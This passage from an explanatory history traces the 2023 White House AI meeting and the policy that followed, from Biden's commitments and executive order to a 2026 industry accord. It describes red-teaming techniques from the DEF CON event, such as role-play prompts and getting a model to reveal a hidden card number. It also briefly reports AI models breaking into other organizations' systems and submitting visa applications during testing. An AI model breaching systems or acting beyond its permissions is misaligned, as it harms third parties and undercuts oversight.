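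The remark can be confused with Biden's July 21 speech introducing the commitments. The Japan Times (2023) reported that in July he had evoked AI's "enormous" risk and promise at a White House meeting with tech leaders, which out of context could easily be mistaken for the May 4 meeting. The quickest way to tell the two apart is by the nouns, since Biden spoke of "potential" and "danger" in May and of "promise" and "risk" in July.

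A fuller account of the visit could still come from people who worked for Biden. *The Bitter Struggle* is by two former White House officials, Collins and Ben Buchanan, who was Biden's special adviser on AI. According to the publisher's description, the book includes scenes in which AI chief executives "gave private warnings about their own creations," which is close to what Biden asked of his guests on May 4. The remark itself does not appear in the description.

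## What the government and the companies did afterwards

At the May 4 meeting in the Roosevelt Room, the executives promised only to keep talking, so any effect of the meeting would have to show up in later policy. A good deal of policy followed, though much of it was already under way before the meeting.

### The May 4 package

The administration had already announced the three measures on the morning of the meeting, so the meeting cannot have produced them. The measures show that the White House mostly followed through on its plans.

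The National Science Foundation named the winning proposals for the seven research institutes on the day of the meeting, having asked for proposals more than a year earlier. The University of Maryland led an institute on trustworthy AI, the University of California, Santa Barbara, one on cybersecurity, and the University of Minnesota one on farming and forestry in a changing climate. The program continued under President Trump, and in July 2025 the foundation announced another $100 million for AI institutes.

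The Office of Management and Budget had promised draft rules on federal agencies' use of AI for the summer of 2023 but did not publish them until November 1. It issued the final memorandum in March 2024. Agencies had until December 1, 2024, to test and monitor any AI that could affect people's rights or safety, and had to stop using systems that fell short unless they obtained a waiver or an extension. A 2020 law had already required the budget office to write such guidance, so the meeting does little to explain why it was issued. The Trump administration replaced the memorandum in April 2025 but kept several of its main features, including a chief AI officer at each agency and minimum safeguards for high-impact uses.

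The hacking test took place at DEF CON in August 2023. Its organizers counted 2,244 participants, who held more than 17,000 conversations with eight language models. Cohere and Meta had joined the test since May. Participants worked through 21 challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number or invent a false claim about a public figure, and succeeded in about 15 percent of the conversations. The organizers' 2024 report found that effective attacks often looked like ordinary use, such as asking a model to play a role or stating something false and letting it agree. Bloomberg reported that one student got a model to agree that 9 plus 10 is 21.

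This was useful evidence that fairly ordinary users could get around the safeguards, but much less useful for holding any particular company to account, because the organizers hid the models' identities from participants. The organizers ran a second event in 2024, but it tested an open model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI rather than the leading companies' new products.

### The July commitments

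On July 21, 2023, eleven weeks after the meeting, seven companies made voluntary commitments at the White House. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which had all been in the Roosevelt Room in May, were joined by Amazon, Inflection and Meta.

The commitments covered all three topics from the May discussion. On transparency, the companies promised to publish reports on new models that described their limitations and the results of safety tests. On evaluation, they promised to have their own staff and outside experts attack models before release to find dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. On security, they promised to reward outsiders who reported flaws and to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need to copy it. They also agreed to share information about risks, develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and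 images, study harms such as bias, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

Within three months of the May meeting, the companies had made written promises on the subjects their executives had discussed there. This is the best evidence that the meeting had an effect. But these were obvious subjects for anyone worried about AI in 2023, and the White House had been in contact with the companies before May. The meeting may have sped up the promises, but there is no good evidence that they depended on it.

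The commitments were also narrower than the list suggests. Promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than those already released, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. The reports did not have to describe training data, the main thing companies were keeping secret when O'Brien and Boak covered the May meeting. The commitments had no inspector, no penalties and few measurable targets, and the companies intended them to last only until regulation covered substantially the same issues. The Federal Trade Commission could perhaps have treated a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice, but the loose wording would have made such a case difficult to bring.

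Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) graded all sixteen on their public conduct. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, while the average was only a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where most scored zero. The grades counted only what companies had disclosed, so some may have had good security that they did not make public. But two years after promising more openness, many had not disclosed enough for outsiders to check whether they had kept their commitments.

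### Executive Order 14110

Biden turned part of this into a legal duty on October 30, 2023, when he signed Executive Order 14110. Most of its provisions instructed federal agencies; the main exception was a reporting rule for developers of the most powerful models. The policy database AGORA, in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, classifies the order as applying primarily to government and not to the private sector.

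The order's interim threshold was a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The general threshold was probably several times more computation than any model had used by then. A company training such a model, or planning to, had to tell the Commerce Department about:

- its training plans and how it protected them from theft or sabotage
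- who owned and held the model weights, and how it guarded them
- the results of its safety tests and what it had done about any problems

Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report where these were and how powerful they were.

Biden based the reporting rule on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct industry for national defense and collect information about it. Some Republicans and business groups objected that Congress had not written the law for this purpose. The rule was a modest use of the law, however. Companies had to disclose their test results, but they did not need a license or the government's approval to release a model, even if the results were alarming.

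The administration said in January 2024 that it had begun requiring the reports. In September the Commerce Department proposed making them quarterly but never finalized the rule. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The White House said three days later that the order's requirements would "stifle" private innovation.

Biden's Commerce Department set up an AI Safety Institute, which in August 2024 signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. The Trump administration kept the institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Trump's 2026 executive order let the government examine the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release, Newsday reported. Participation was voluntary. The White House planned to share its vetting framework only with companies that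 might take part, Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that August.

### The accord of September 29, 2026

Trump hosted a lunch for AI executives at the White House on September 29, 2026. It was much larger than Harris's meeting, with 31 guests according to *Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg among 31 guests* (Stanciuc, 2026). Three of the four chief executives from the 2023 meeting attended: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. *'We can't stifle it'* (Kinnard, 2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, represented the company. Sam Altman said on CNBC that day that OpenAI sometimes chose not to train a model for safety reasons.

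Six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose title uses Trump's preferred name for AI. They were Amodei, Pichai, Brockman, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, by then part of SpaceX. Stan (2026) reported in *‘This is a start’* that Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended, but neither Microsoft nor Amazon signed. Both companies had signed Biden's commitments in July 2023.

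Zuckerberg's position had changed the most. In May 2023 the White House left him out because it wanted companies that were "currently leading" in AI. In 2026 he came up with the accord, which was meant to restrain companies including Meta. Meta wrote the first draft, and he circulated it. He started thinking about the accord at a state dinner the week before, according to a source in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). Huang and administration officials helped shape the text, according to two Politico sources cited by Stan.

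The document runs to fewer than 400 words. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described its four layers of checks. Each company should:

1. monitor its models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure they do not break into other systems
2. have an internal team confirm that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems
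3. hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the same controls
4. have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and oversee the fixes

The line about break-ins clearly came from the companies' own disclosures. Anthropic had disclosed four cases of its Claude models getting into other organizations' systems during testing, and OpenAI and Meta had reported incidents of their own. These incidents were far more immediate reasons for an accord than anything from May 2023.

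The outside auditor and the board committee are improvements on the July 2023 commitments, which did not say who inside a company should check that it was keeping them. The accord is weaker on openness. Under its four layers, the auditors' findings go to the board, with no requirement to publish them. The accord also leaves out bias, privacy and the marking of AI-generated content, which were prominent in Biden's version. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) point out in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies already took some of the steps or had already promised to.

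### "Stifle" and "danger"

On the day of the lunch, while unveiling a government chatbot, Trump promised that he would "never stifle the growth" of a technology he expected to outdo the industrial revolution. Biden had given equal weight to "enormous potential and enormous danger" and asked the executives what would protect society, whereas the threat Trump had in mind was the government getting in the way of growth. Amodei, one of the lunch guests, gave the warning that day, and Rugaber and colleagues quoted him as saying, "The technology has very real risks."

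The two presidents differed less in what they asked of the companies that day. Biden proposed no limit on AI in his May remark. Both administrations got public promises from the companies and let them test their own products and decide when to release them. Both also pointed to existing law as a safeguard. Harris reminded the companies that they had to obey it, and Trump said "we automatically have regulation" through the Justice Department and the FBI, Kinnard reported.

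Trump called the accord "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would be "policing each other," according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). Musk described it as "grading each other's homework," according to *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), an AFP explainer carried by the Ugandan newspaper New Vision.

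Biden followed his voluntary commitments with compulsory reporting within about three months. The 2026 accord, by contrast, states that its steps may eventually belong in law, but Trump had already revoked the closest thing to such a law.

### Since the accord

The Trump administration's follow-up has gone further than the word "voluntary" might suggest. On October 4, Trump named the leaders of a "Super Intelligence Force" to oversee AI, including the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). A State Department spokesman said an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing, and this prompted the task force's first action (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). By mid-October the task force had adopted a charter and was telling companies to report incidents. It warned that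 "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

On December 3, the task force and the six companies agreed on the accord's first deadlines. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the promises remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every deadline without a completed audit.

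### The argument over the meeting's effects

The case that the 2023 meeting began a real policy effort comes mainly from the Biden White House, whose fact sheet described the October order as building on the work that had led to the companies' commitments. The timing partly supports this. The administration went from a conversation in May to written promises in July and a legal duty to report in October, which is fast for the federal government. When Biden signed the order, the Associated Press reported that he had pressed technology executives and civil society advocates about AI at several gatherings while his staff worked on it. Bruce Reed, who had attended the May 4 meeting, told the news agency that Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone." Reed also mentioned fake images of Biden and his dog, voice cloning, and a *Mission: Impossible* film that Biden had watched at Camp David,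 so the meeting was at most one influence among many.

Critics thought the White House had given the companies too much say. After the July commitments, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the Associated Press that a closed-door process with companies was not enough. She argued that a wider public debate would raise issues the companies would never volunteer to address, because some could hurt their business models. Paul Barrett of New York University's Stern School of Business said Congress needed to act because nobody could enforce the commitments.

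The 2026 accord revived the same dispute. New Vision reported that the French lawyer Eric Barbry asked who would punish companies that broke it, but said such codes "cannot simply be brushed aside" while calls for regulation are growing. Shri Narayanan of the University of Southern California saw the accord as an attempt to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate, including on safety. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that anyone should put "so much faith in self-policing." Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told Rugaber and colleagues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

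The critics have the stronger argument about control. Neither the July commitments, Biden's order nor Trump's accord gave the government power to stop a company from releasing a model, and the only compulsory federal duty on developers lasted less than fifteen months. Biden's defenders are right that he did more than collect promises, and compulsory reporting might have led to stricter rules if it had survived. The meeting itself contributed only modestly to these measures. It probably helped the White House get the July commitments sooner, but the agencies had already started on the May package, and Biden had many other reasons to sign the order.
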